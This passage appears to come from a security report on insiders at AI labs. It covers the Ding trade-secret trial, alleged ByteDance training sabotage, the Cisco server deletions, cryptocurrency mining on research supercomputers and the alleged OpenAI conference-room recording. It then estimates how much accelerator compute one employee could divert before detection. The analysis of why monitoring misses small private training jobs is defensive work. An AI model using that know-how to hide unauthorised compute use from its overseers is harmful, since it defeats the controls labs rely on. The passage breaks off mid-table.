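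Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August 2026. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to any official. Chhabria concluded that by late 2023 Ding merely intended "to make money off the Chinese government".

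This puts Ding closer to the malicious employee acting on his own behalf than to the recruited agent. The Wire China's account also suggests that he went looking for a better job himself. He started talking to a recruiter in August 2020, and from 2021 to early 2022 the recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies, with little result.

### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, which relies on the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, puts it at $25,000.

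The maximum was ten years for each theft count, but as in Thompson's case, the recommended range depended heavily on financial loss. The defence argued for a range of zero to six months on the grounds that Google had suffered no actual loss and prosecutors could not show Ding had intended any. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that his lawyers cited the judge's own finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his startup going. They asked for three months of home confinement, partly so he could keep caring for his eight-year-old son. They also said his career was over and he might have to leave the country.

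Chhabria described the theft as a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and rejected a sentence without prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he said that the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of the offence. He therefore imposed a sentence about twice the top of the range, though still short compared with the maximum. Thompson's judge went below the range, which started at more than 11 years, and imposed no further prison time. Loss is a poor measure of harm when a thief copies documents that the victim can still use, and it barely counts the harm prevented by catching the thief before he can exploit them.

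The Justice Department is appealing Ding's espionage acquittal, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October 2026 the State Department also sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft. China's commerce ministry objected, and MiraclePlus denied ever investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said in the indictment that Ding had signed an agreement in November 2023 that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital. Both accounts could be true if the money never arrived.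 The sanctions will matter little to Zhisuan itself, which Ding's lawyers had already described as defunct.

### What the documents were worth without the machines

Ding took information about how to build and run an accelerator fleet. All seven categories of trade secrets consist of documents or technical specifications. Prosecutors did not allege in the indictment that he ran his own work on Google's accelerators, disrupted anyone else's, or copied model weights. The case is therefore evidence of how an insider can remove information over many months, but it provides little evidence of how soon Google would notice an unauthorized job on its accelerators.

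On a slide at the Beijing pitch, Ding claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of accelerator cards. In a document for colleagues, Zhisuan referred to Google's ten-thousand-card platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

They would also have needed GPUs. In early 2023 Ding and Rongshu's chairman discussed acquiring a large number of Nvidia A100s or H100s, but they planned to raise only $5 million to $8 million. That is at most $800 per GPU for 10,000 GPUs, and a data-centre GPU of that class costs many times as much. Ding looked instead for partners that had computing hardware. He wrote that Lingang, the state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan and provide computing if the head of MiraclePlus took part.

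In the ratio D/(kA), stolen methods multiply the attackers' compute, A, by a factor k. A startup with almost no machines gains little from even a large k. The size of k is disputed. The prosecution's experts thought the documents would save years of design work, but a Chinese firm that considered hiring Ding worried that Google's engineers might adapt badly elsewhere because its infrastructure was so specialised. TPU designs are particularly hard to use because the thief would have to manufacture the chips. The software for linking and managing GPUs should transfer more easily, because Google buys its GPUs from an outside supplier and other companies can buy similar ones.

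The danger would have been greater if the documents had reached an organisation that already ran a large fleet. Ding's list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned Chinese supercomputer company, and a research institute of the telephone operator China Mobile. Either could probably have used a better cluster manager much sooner than Zhisuan, but the trial produced no evidence that Ding had given the documents to them or to anyone else.

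## Employees who sabotaged or diverted computing clusters

Unlike Ding, who copied documents from Google, some insiders have interfered with the machines themselves. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern it accused of sabotaging the training of AI models. A former Cisco engineer deleted hundreds of the company's virtual servers in 2018, about five months after he resigned. Staff and researchers in Russia, Australia and the United States mined cryptocurrency on supercomputers meant for science. The owners' losses ranged from under $20,000 to about $2.4 million. These sums are small next to the budget of a large AI company, so the cases are more useful as evidence of how such misuse is discovered.

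### Tampering with training jobs at ByteDance

Tian Keyu, a Peking University student who interned on ByteDance's commercial technology team, is almost certainly the intern whom the TrojAI report cited as a reason to worry about junior staff. In October 2024, people on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had planted malicious code in the company's AI training system. On 19 October, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for interfering with training tasks, but denied much of the rest (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*).

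ByteDance gave more detail in an internal disciplinary notice on 5 November. The company alleged that Tian tampered with code in June and July because he was dissatisfied with how his team allocated resources. Its account differs from the rumour on most important points.

| Point | Rumour | ByteDance's version |
|---|---|---|
| Machines affected | More than 8,000 GPUs | "Seriously exaggerated"; no figure of its own |
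| Loss | Up to $10 million, or tens of millions | "Seriously exaggerated"; it later sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) |
| Target | The company's large language model | A research project; no effect on its large models, commercial projects or online business |
| Method | Injecting code and altering parameters on a group of GPU machines | Tampering with code |
| Conduct afterwards | Sat in meetings about the damage "pretending to be clueless" | Repeatedly denied wrongdoing |

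The headline on Rogelberg's article stated the $10 million loss as fact, although her text attributes it to social media posts.

ByteDance also had an interest in how large the damage appeared. In October, rumours were making its systems look fragile, so it had reason to play the damage down. Its lawsuit gave it reason to claim as much as it could prove, yet it asked for only about a tenth of the $10 million. *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* (Chen, 2024) reported that a Beijing court had accepted the case and that the company also wanted a public apology. Legal experts cited by TechNode (2024) thought the sum matched ByteDance's direct losses, including wasted computing power.

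At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, 8 million yuan would pay for about 550,000 GPU-hours. That is roughly 375 GPUs running throughout June and July, or 8,000 GPUs running for just under three days. The size of the claim is therefore not enough to determine how many machines were involved.

According to a ByteDance insider who spoke to Yicai, Tian repeatedly denied the accusation, blamed another intern and reported the alleged defamation to the police. Because this account comes from inside the company suing him, it may leave out his best points. If he and another intern could both edit the code, the case depends on whether ByteDance can prove who made each change. Press reports of the suit did not explain how the company discovered the tampering or what evidence linked Tian to it.

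Chinese companies often sue employees, but Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) calls it unusual to sue an intern, and for so much money. TechNode reported that ByteDance might also pursue criminal charges if the evidence showed intentional damage. The court does not appear to have published a judgment.

Tian was an intern, but his standing as a researcher was higher than that title suggests. In December 2024, a paper on image generation that listed him first among five authors won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. ByteDance's commercial technology department had published the paper with Peking University. An intern who leads research of that quality needs to change training code and run it on many machines, which is enough access to spoil a training job.

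Other AI companies should also expect to encounter the alleged motive. Accelerators are scarce, so giving machines to one team usually means making another wait. An employee who resents the outcome can waste the other team's machines by corrupting a training job, which then uses as much power and machine time as a good one but produces an unusable model. Because training jobs often fail for innocent reasons, colleagues will probably look for an ordinary bug before they suspect sabotage.

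### Deleted servers at Cisco

Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh worked on Cisco's platform team from August 2016 until he resigned in April 2018. According to ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack*, the job gave him access to the servers behind Webex Teams, Cisco's application for video meetings, messaging and file sharing. Cisco rented those servers from AWS. On 24 September 2018, Ramesh accessed Cisco's AWS environment without permission and ran code from his Google Cloud account that deleted 456 virtual machines.

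More than 16,000 Webex Teams accounts stopped working, some for as long as two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million of staff time on repairs and refunded more than $1 million to customers, according to *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco’s Network* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Ramesh did not compromise any customer data.

Ramesh pleaded guilty in August 2020 to intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage. The offence carried up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*San Jose Man Pleads Guilty To Damaging Cisco's Network*, 2020). Judge Lucy Koh sentenced him that December to 24 months in prison, one year of supervised release and a $15,000 fine. Prosecutors gave no motive in either press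 release. Ramesh admitted only to consciously disregarding a substantial risk of harming Cisco, not to intending the outage.

ITPro reports that Ramesh used his AWS key, a credential for sending commands to Amazon's control plane. If so, the key still worked five months after he left, and Cisco could have prevented the incident by cancelling it. This makes Ramesh a better example of the former-employee threat than Thompson, who had no remaining access to cancel. A company may cancel a departing engineer's login and still miss such keys, because engineers often create them for automated programs and store them outside the company's main list of accounts.

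The case also shows that deleting machines takes much less effort than restoring them. One person running one program caused up to two weeks of disruption. Deletion at an AI lab could be worse if it included the checkpoints of a model in training. A company can rebuild a server from a template, but if it has no backup of a lost checkpoint, it would have to repeat the training that produced it.

### Mining on research supercomputers

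An employee who mines cryptocurrency at work diverts compute without deliberately damaging anything, and keeps the coins while the employer pays for the machines and electricity. In the following three cases, employees used their existing access to a scientific research cluster to run their own work. None of the cases involved an AI company's accelerators, but a dishonest researcher at an AI lab might try a similar method.

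The US case came to light first. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds research, pays for supercomputers at several universities. Its internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reported in *OIG SAR 50* (2014) that a researcher had used two of these machines to mine bitcoins. He used more than $150,000 worth of computing to produce coins then worth between $8,000 and $10,000. He claimed to have been testing the computers, but neither university had authorised any tests. Both universities noted that he had worked remotely and might have tried to hide his activity, for example by accessing one supercomputer through a mirror site in Europe.

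The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021) explains how he was found out. One weekend, staff at the first computing centre noticed that his account had an open connection to a site outside the United States. They cut the connection and checked whether an outsider had taken over the account. The researcher told them the activity was part of his research. The centre investigated anyway, found that he was mining cryptocurrency, and alerted the other NSF supercomputing centres. A second centre then discovered that he had been mining there too, from his home and office computers in another state. His own institution searched its machines and found that he had used them to mine a different currency, Litecoin.

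Unlike Google's investigator, who took Ding's word, the supercomputing centre checked the researcher's explanation and shared its suspicion, which exposed misuse at two other institutions. Both centres also froze the accounts of his entire research group, which harmed people who may have done nothing wrong.

Authorities never prosecuted the researcher. He was an authorised user, and investigators did not find enough evidence of unauthorised access to support criminal charges. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *OIG Semiannual Report September 2014* (2014) adds that they could not establish criminal intent. They recommended a three-year ban from federal funding, but the researcher and NSF eventually agreed on an 18-month ban and 100 hours of community service.

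Investigators had recommended that NSF recover the roughly 78 bitcoins, and their price had risen about a hundredfold by the time of the auction. The sale brought in more than five times what the computing had cost. It returned almost $820,000 to the agency, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018).

The state institute that built the first Soviet nuclear weapon is in Sarov, a closed Russian city. Three of its employees mined bitcoins on one of its supercomputers between May and September 2017, mostly at night and on computers that nobody was using, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019). The supercomputer could reportedly perform a quadrillion operations per second, which was a lot for a research centre then, though a single modern AI accelerator can match it in less precise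 arithmetic.

The institute kept the supercomputer on a network isolated from the internet. Miners need some outside contact to receive work and submit results, so the isolation should have made mining very difficult. Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018) reports that the engineers were caught after they connected the machine to the internet. A defence lawyer quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019) said his clients had written special software to avoid detection and had mined some bitcoins before anyone stopped them, but he did not say how many. In a statement quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab*, the institute admitted only to an "attempt". The court's account describes months of activity, which fits the lawyer's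 version better.

The court put the damage at $17,700, but the sentences were the harshest in any of the mining cases. Andrei Rybkin received three years and three months in a penal colony, and Andrei Shatokhin received a suspended sentence of four years. Denis Baykov paid a fine of 450,000 roubles, about $7,000. The sentences were probably severe because connecting a nuclear weapons laboratory's computers to the internet could do much more harm than the loss of computing time. The court also convicted Rybkin of spreading a harmful computer virus.

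CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, hired Jonathan Khoo in January 2018 as a contractor for data archiving and software support. Within weeks, he was mining cryptocurrency on two of its high-performance computers. He ran 2,903 command scripts on them and mined A$9,422 worth of Ethereum and Monero in just over a month, according to iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer*. CSIRO put the cost of the lost capacity at A$76,668.

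Khoo's mining seriously slowed the computers. CSIRO detected the problem and immediately reported it to the police, who searched his home in March 2018, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020). He confessed almost at once. Other users of the computers included the Royal Australian Navy and a heart research institute, and the police said he had diverted capacity from medical research and climate modelling. The magistrate called his behaviour reckless given the complexity of the system, though it caused no permanent damage. She sentenced him to 15 months, to be served in the community, including 300 hours of community service.

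Khoo, like the American researcher, had permission to use the machines. Australian prosecutors could still secure a conviction because they charged him with impairing the system by modifying data without authorisation, an offence that does not depend on how he got in. The American investigators focused on whether the access itself was unauthorised, which is hard to prove against someone with a valid account.

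Police were also investigating two IT staff at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology over an apparent mining scheme in February 2018, according to Information Age's *CSIRO cryptocurrency miner pleads guilty*. The price of bitcoin had peaked shortly before. If high prices drew employees into mining, the rising value of AI computing may tempt staff with access to accelerators.

### What the miners gained and the owners lost

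CSIRO lost about A$8 for every A$1 of cryptocurrency Khoo mined. In the NSF case, the computing cost between 15 and 19 times what the coins were worth when investigators first valued them. The ratios were lower, at about 3.5 and 6.4, in the two cloud-mining prosecutions that were compared with Thompson's case. One likely reason for the difference is that a scientific supercomputer is poorly suited to mining, which leaves much of its capability unused. The owners also counted costs differently, and CSIRO included hardware and software.

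None of this deterred the miners, because someone else was paying for the machines. A business would not spend $152,000 to earn $10,000, but an employee who pays nothing profits from any return. An insider's earnings are therefore a poor guide to how much computing they took.

A researcher who secretly trains a model on accelerators would waste less of the computing than someone who mines cryptocurrency, and may get nearly the full value of each hour, because the accelerators were built for AI work. Secret training is also a more plausible private use today than it was in 2018. Demand for AI computing has grown enormously since then, and Ethereum, one of the currencies Khoo mined, no longer uses mining.

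How much the owner loses depends on what else the machines would have been doing. The Sarov institute lost relatively little from the use of computers that would otherwise have sat idle at night. On a cluster as full as Meta's, a private job usually displaces approved work, so the company loses close to the full value of the computing time.

### How the cases compare

The table adds Thompson and Ding to the cases above. The detection time for ByteDance assumes that the tampering began on or after 1 June and that the company knew about it when it dismissed Tian in August. The times for Sarov and CSIRO assume that the mining stopped when somebody noticed it.

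| Case | Access held | Harm | Scale | Time to detection | Means of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 (alleged) | Intern with access to training code | Sabotaged training | 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) claimed | At most three months | Not public |
| Cisco, 2018 | Former engineer, reportedly with a working cloud key | Deleted servers | 456 virtual machines; about $2.4 million | Probably hours | Probably the outage itself |
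| Sarov, 2017 | Staff of the nuclear centre | Mining | $17,700 | Three to five months | Connection to the internet |
| CSIRO, 2018 | IT contractor | Mining | A$76,668 | Just over a month | Slow machines |
| NSF, reported 2014 | Authorised researcher | Mining | More than $152,000 | Not public | Foreign connection at a weekend |
| Thompson, 2019 | None; used stolen credentials | Data theft and mining | More than 30 organisations; at least $40 million | 117 days for the Capital One data | Email from a stranger |
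| Ding, 2022–23 | Google software engineer | Trade-secret theft | 1,255 documents | 587 days | Tip about his pitch to investors |

People who disrupted other people's work seem to have been discovered sooner than those who copied information. Webex customers would have noticed at once that their accounts had stopped working, and CSIRO's computers became slower, but nobody missed the files that Ding and Thompson copied. Seven cases are too few to prove a pattern, but it probably holds more widely because disruption is easier to notice than copying.

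In the cases where the means of detection was published, no owner caught the person by comparing their computing use with their allowance. The supercomputing centre noticed a strange connection, and CSIRO noticed poor performance. Both were side effects of mining, and a private AI job might not produce either. Mining requires constant contact with the outside world, while a training job can run for weeks on data already inside the company. On a busy cluster, the displaced work waits a little longer in the queue, which happens every day for legitimate reasons.

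AI companies have some advantages over the research institutions in detecting diverted computing. Accelerators are so expensive that companies meter their use closely, and a team that loses thousands of them will want to know why. An insider who took a large share of a cluster would probably face questions within days, but a small job submitted under a plausible project name could go unnoticed for much longer.

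All the diversions in the table were tiny for a modern fleet. At $2 per GPU-hour, a 100,000-GPU training job like Meta's costs $200,000 an hour, so the NSF researcher's $152,000 would run it for about 46 minutes, and ByteDance's entire claim would run it for five and a half hours. The cases therefore provide no direct evidence of what happens when an insider tries to take a strategically important amount of computing.

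### Cases that nobody discovered

The table includes only people who were caught or accused and whose cases became public, so they may not be typical of insiders in general. Suppose 100 employees run small private jobs, and their company catches only the five whose jobs slow other people down. Someone reading the public cases would then conclude that insiders usually slow the machines, though 95 of the 100 did not.

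The known detection times are probably shorter than is typical, for a similar reason. A scheme that began in 2024 and takes five years to discover cannot appear in a list compiled in 2026, and a scheme that ended before the owner noticed may never appear.

Some institutions are also more likely than others to make a case public. All three mining cases involved publicly owned or publicly funded machines. NSF's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and CSIRO went straight to the police. A private company can often dismiss an employee quietly and avoid the embarrassment. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but confirmed this publicly only in October, after rumours had spread. The lack of a well-documented mining case at an AI company in this group is therefore only weak evidence that employees there do not do it.

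These cases cannot show how often employees misuse computing clusters, because nobody knows how many tried or how many succeeded. A company could learn more about what its monitoring misses by asking a trusted employee to run unauthorised jobs of different sizes, without warning the people who monitor the cluster, and recording how long each job runs before it is stopped.

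## The 2026 OpenAI recording case and access inside AI labs

In October 2026 FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the allegations. If the allegations are true, he was trying to record senior staff's conversations, whereas Ding and Thompson copied files. The arrest also drew attention to the broader weakness of how much of a lab's technical work an ordinary employee can read.

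### The recorder and the arrest

OpenAI hired Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national and US permanent resident, in July 2025. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that on 30 September 2026, employees found the recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier.

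The room had no camera, so OpenAI added one. On 5 October the camera filmed Alfozan entering the room and looking behind the television. Security staff opened a bag he left unattended in another room that day and found his identification, wallet and a similar recorder. Older footage showed him near the conference room, which he was not authorized to use, at least six times in September. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket, and OpenAI fired him.

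In a statement quoted in Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, OpenAI said it had used its own models to work out what the device was and where it came from, and had identified a specific employee. OpenAI sells AI models, so it benefits from giving this account. The evidence reported from the criminal complaint is more conventional: camera footage, the second recorder and records of what Alfozan typed. A model could have helped by searching those records quickly, but OpenAI did not explain in the statement what its models did.

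### What he allegedly asked AI tools

Prosecutors allege that between 17 August and 16 September Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find out about OpenAI's meeting rooms. He asked where outside partners usually met staff and what meetings a particular room had that day, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*. He also asked about room capacities, calendars and the places where "leadership and exec" met.

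Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times, identifies the tool as Codex, OpenAI's own product. Prosecutors say he also repeatedly asked it about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September, and he allegedly tried afterwards to get details of the meeting and any related internal context, such as workplace chat messages on Slack.

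Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask how to build a continuous recorder, disguise it, encrypt its memory card and listen live through a browser. Using that account would have kept the questions out of his work account's records.

Prosecutors also described frequent WhatsApp messages between Alfozan and an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, the latest on 5 October. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, the royal urged him to join a new Saudi AI initiative. Alfozan agreed, but said he would not leave until his stock vested. OpenAI had granted him $2.2 million in equity when he joined.

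The job offer does not show that anyone told Alfozan to spy. In a filing quoted in The Standard's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors said he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. Saudi Arabia has used an insider at an American technology company before. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, was sentenced to 42 months in prison for passing on private information about users associated with critics of the kingdom. His case makes the US government's suspicion plausible, but it is not evidence against Alfozan.

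### One charge and a disputed purpose

Alfozan faces a single charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The 27 October indictment does not include trade-secret theft or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and stressed how narrow the charge was.

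The narrow charge also makes the prosecutors' task easier, because they do not have to prove that a conversation was a trade secret or that Alfozan meant to benefit a foreign state. The espionage counts against Ding failed on the second point.

On 23 November prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer. These included recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings from throughout September, many of them about "what may be trade secrets", according to Mint's *OpenAI spying case* (2026). He had allegedly transcribed the recordings, sorted them by date and uploaded some to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership with another company.

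His lawyers have answered several of the government's points. Antena 3, Tom's Hardware, The Standard, and Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* reported the replies below.

| Prosecutors' point | Defence reply |
|---|---|
| He recorded meetings he had no right to attend | He was an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions |
| He was in frequent contact with people linked to the Saudi government | He has no special or covert ties to it |
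| Searchers found several electronic devices in his home | They monitor heat, water use and the cat's litter box |
| He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh | He was about to start parental leave and had a US citizenship interview on 6 November |
| His wife and baby left the day after his arrest | Immigration rules required her to leave by 12 October |

The first reply is about his purpose more than his actions. Curiosity about electronics could explain building a recorder, but it is a weaker explanation for keeping a transcribed and sorted archive of other people's meetings, if prosecutors have described the archive accurately.

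Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail on 19 October, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay the whole bond, which would have left him with little to lose by fleeing. In November Vince Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, questioned whether the government could keep holding Alfozan without more evidence. Prosecutors then said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government.

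Tse ordered Alfozan's release on 24 November on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. He remarked that the case was not, for now, about spying, as The Times of Israel reported in *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This doesn't contradict the earlier concession, because an employee can possess secret material without having stolen it. Prosecutors have since asked a judge to return Alfozan to custody because of his Saudi ties, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

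### How long it went on, and what was lost

If Antena 3's account is correct, OpenAI probably took closer to three weeks to discover Alfozan's alleged recording, compared with 117 days at Capital One and 587 at Google. Discovery would have taken two days if the recording began on 28 September, but the later filing makes that unlikely. Antena 3 reports that he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. It also reports more than 160 hours of audio, which one recorder could not have produced in two days. If he did record over three weeks, an earlier installation or another device must have captured most of the meetings.

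OpenAI said in October that, as far as it knew at the time, it had "no indications" that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The statement does not cover conversations or business documents, which prosecutors say he collected. Executives discussing research may reveal which methods worked and which failed. RAND's point that someone can pick up algorithmic insights from a short conversation applies even more to a recorder that runs all day.

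### Code and notes open to many employees

Employees had been complaining about internal access at OpenAI for years before the arrest. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a November 2026 report carried by The Indian Express, that the company kept most of its code in a single shared repository, or monorepo. Anyone who could open the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where some employees feared that a determined person could find crucial information.

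Three of the people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, such as the sandboxes where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their work, and the company did not always test the changes for security problems. The three were worried about attacks from outside, but an employee could also plant a weakness during a routine modification, or exploit one that a colleague had introduced by mistake.

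Two intrusions by outsiders give some idea of what ordinary OpenAI employees could reach with their own logins. In 2023 a hacker took details about OpenAI's GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels available to the whole company, which implies that every employee could read those details. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Hacktron said this gave them access to some internal systems, including OpenAI's monorepo.

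OpenAI disputes that everything was open. It says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It says the monorepo does not contain all of its code or critical details of its models, including the weights. It also says it has restricted access to sensitive research and now reviews its internal tools regularly.

In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. The reassignment came before anyone found the recorder, so the recording case did not prompt it. Its size suggests that OpenAI saw serious gaps in its defences, although a growing threat from AI-assisted hackers could also explain it.

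The critics and the company could both be right, because the monorepo could leave out the weights and still contain training methods or the code that assigns jobs to accelerators. Reading that code would not give an employee permission to run a job, but it could reveal a flaw in the permission checks. The damage a curious engineer could do therefore depends on what OpenAI has moved to the separate repositories, and outsiders cannot verify that.

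Other companies have similar problems. Ding's lawyers described wide access to documents at Google. In late October 2026, Cathedral Systems, a security startup, said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contact information and basic account records.

### What an AI search tool adds

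A repository's size and disorder used to give it some protection. Reuters' sources said the density of OpenAI's monorepo may have deterred some attackers, because permission to open a file is of little use to someone who does not know it exists or cannot understand it. AI agents can now search and explain that much material.

If an employee has permission to read 100,000 documents, reading them all at five minutes each would take about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. With the same permissions, an AI agent that spends five seconds on each document would finish in under six days, and 100 copies working in parallel would need less than an hour and a half. These speeds are only illustrative.

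An agent can also combine pieces of information from different sources. A chat message might mention that an experiment worked, a code change might contain the settings, and a calendar might show who discussed the result. Each is fairly harmless alone, and an employee on another team would probably never connect them. The request for "internal context" about the Saudi ministry's visit is a simple example of asking a tool to do this.

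The tool may also have wider permissions than the person using it. If a company lets its search assistant index every document and does not check each user's rights before answering, an employee could learn the contents of files they cannot open. Nothing reported about the Alfozan case suggests this happened. Most of his alleged questions were about rooms and meetings, and he could have found some of the answers in an ordinary calendar.

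AI search helps defenders in one way, because people who ask questions in plain language leave a readable record of what they wanted to know. Alfozan's first alleged question about meeting rooms came 44 days before anyone found the recorder. But a routine check of the room exposed the device, according to Antena 3, and no published account mentions an earlier alert. Asking about a room's capacity is normal for anyone who organises meetings. The pattern looks suspicious mainly to someone who already knows about the recorder, and a company that investigated every such question would end up investigating many employees who were only organising meetings.

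### Openness against compartments

A compartment is a body of information that only the people working on it can access. It applies least privilege to information, including whatever an agent can find on an employee's behalf.

The case for openness is that researchers build on each other's work. An engineer who can read another team's code can reuse it, or notice that it has the same bug as their own. Machine learning grew out of universities, where scientists discuss their methods freely. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture to attract staff and encourage breakthroughs.

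Competition also discourages labs from compartmentalizing access, because access controls slow the lab that adds them but not its rivals. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's most dangerous adversaries. He was describing the companies' priorities, not defending them.

In a 2023 memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared the memo with some board members after the GPT-4 intrusion. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who argue that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can see.

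The disagreement is partly about quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its rivals, and compartments would cut the chance of losing that lead to theft from 30% to 10%. They would save 1.2 months of lead on average, so they would be worth having if they delayed research by less than that. A lab that puts the risk of theft at 5% would reasonably refuse them. But if stolen methods also strengthen a hostile government, the public loses more than the lab does, and a lab that considers only its own interests will build too few compartments.

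AI search tools give labs more reason to compartmentalize information, because labs can no longer rely on it being hard to find. The tools may also make compartments less of a hindrance to research. An assistant could tell a researcher that another team has solved a similar problem and whom to ask, without revealing the solution.

Compartments would still not stop insiders who, like Ding, take material close to their own work. A recorder in an executive conference room would bypass them, because executives with access to many projects discuss those projects there. OpenAI trains staff to guard against leaks from such rooms by wiping whiteboards after meetings, in case someone has compromised the cleaners.

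## How much accelerator time one insider could redirect

The known diversions were so small that an estimate of how much one employee could take has to combine published fleet sizes with assumptions about the employee. On the assumptions below, an employee who secretly used 1% of a fleet of 200,000 accelerators for three weeks would get computing equal to about 7% of what was used to train GPT-4. An executive who could order the allocation openly might get more than 80 times as much.

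### The formula and a worked example

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The amount an insider could obtain is:

FLOP = accelerators in the fleet × share diverted × peak speed × utilisation × time to detection

Peak speed is the largest number of operations an accelerator can perform per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a real job achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

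An insider who diverted 1% of a fleet of 200,000 chips similar to Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, would have 2,000 chips. At a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, each chip would perform 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and together they would perform 8 × 10¹⁷. Over 21 days, or about 1.8 million seconds, they would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

AI companies rarely publish how much computing they used to train a model. Outside estimates are about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025.

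| | 1% diverted | 10% diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 2,000 | 20,000 |
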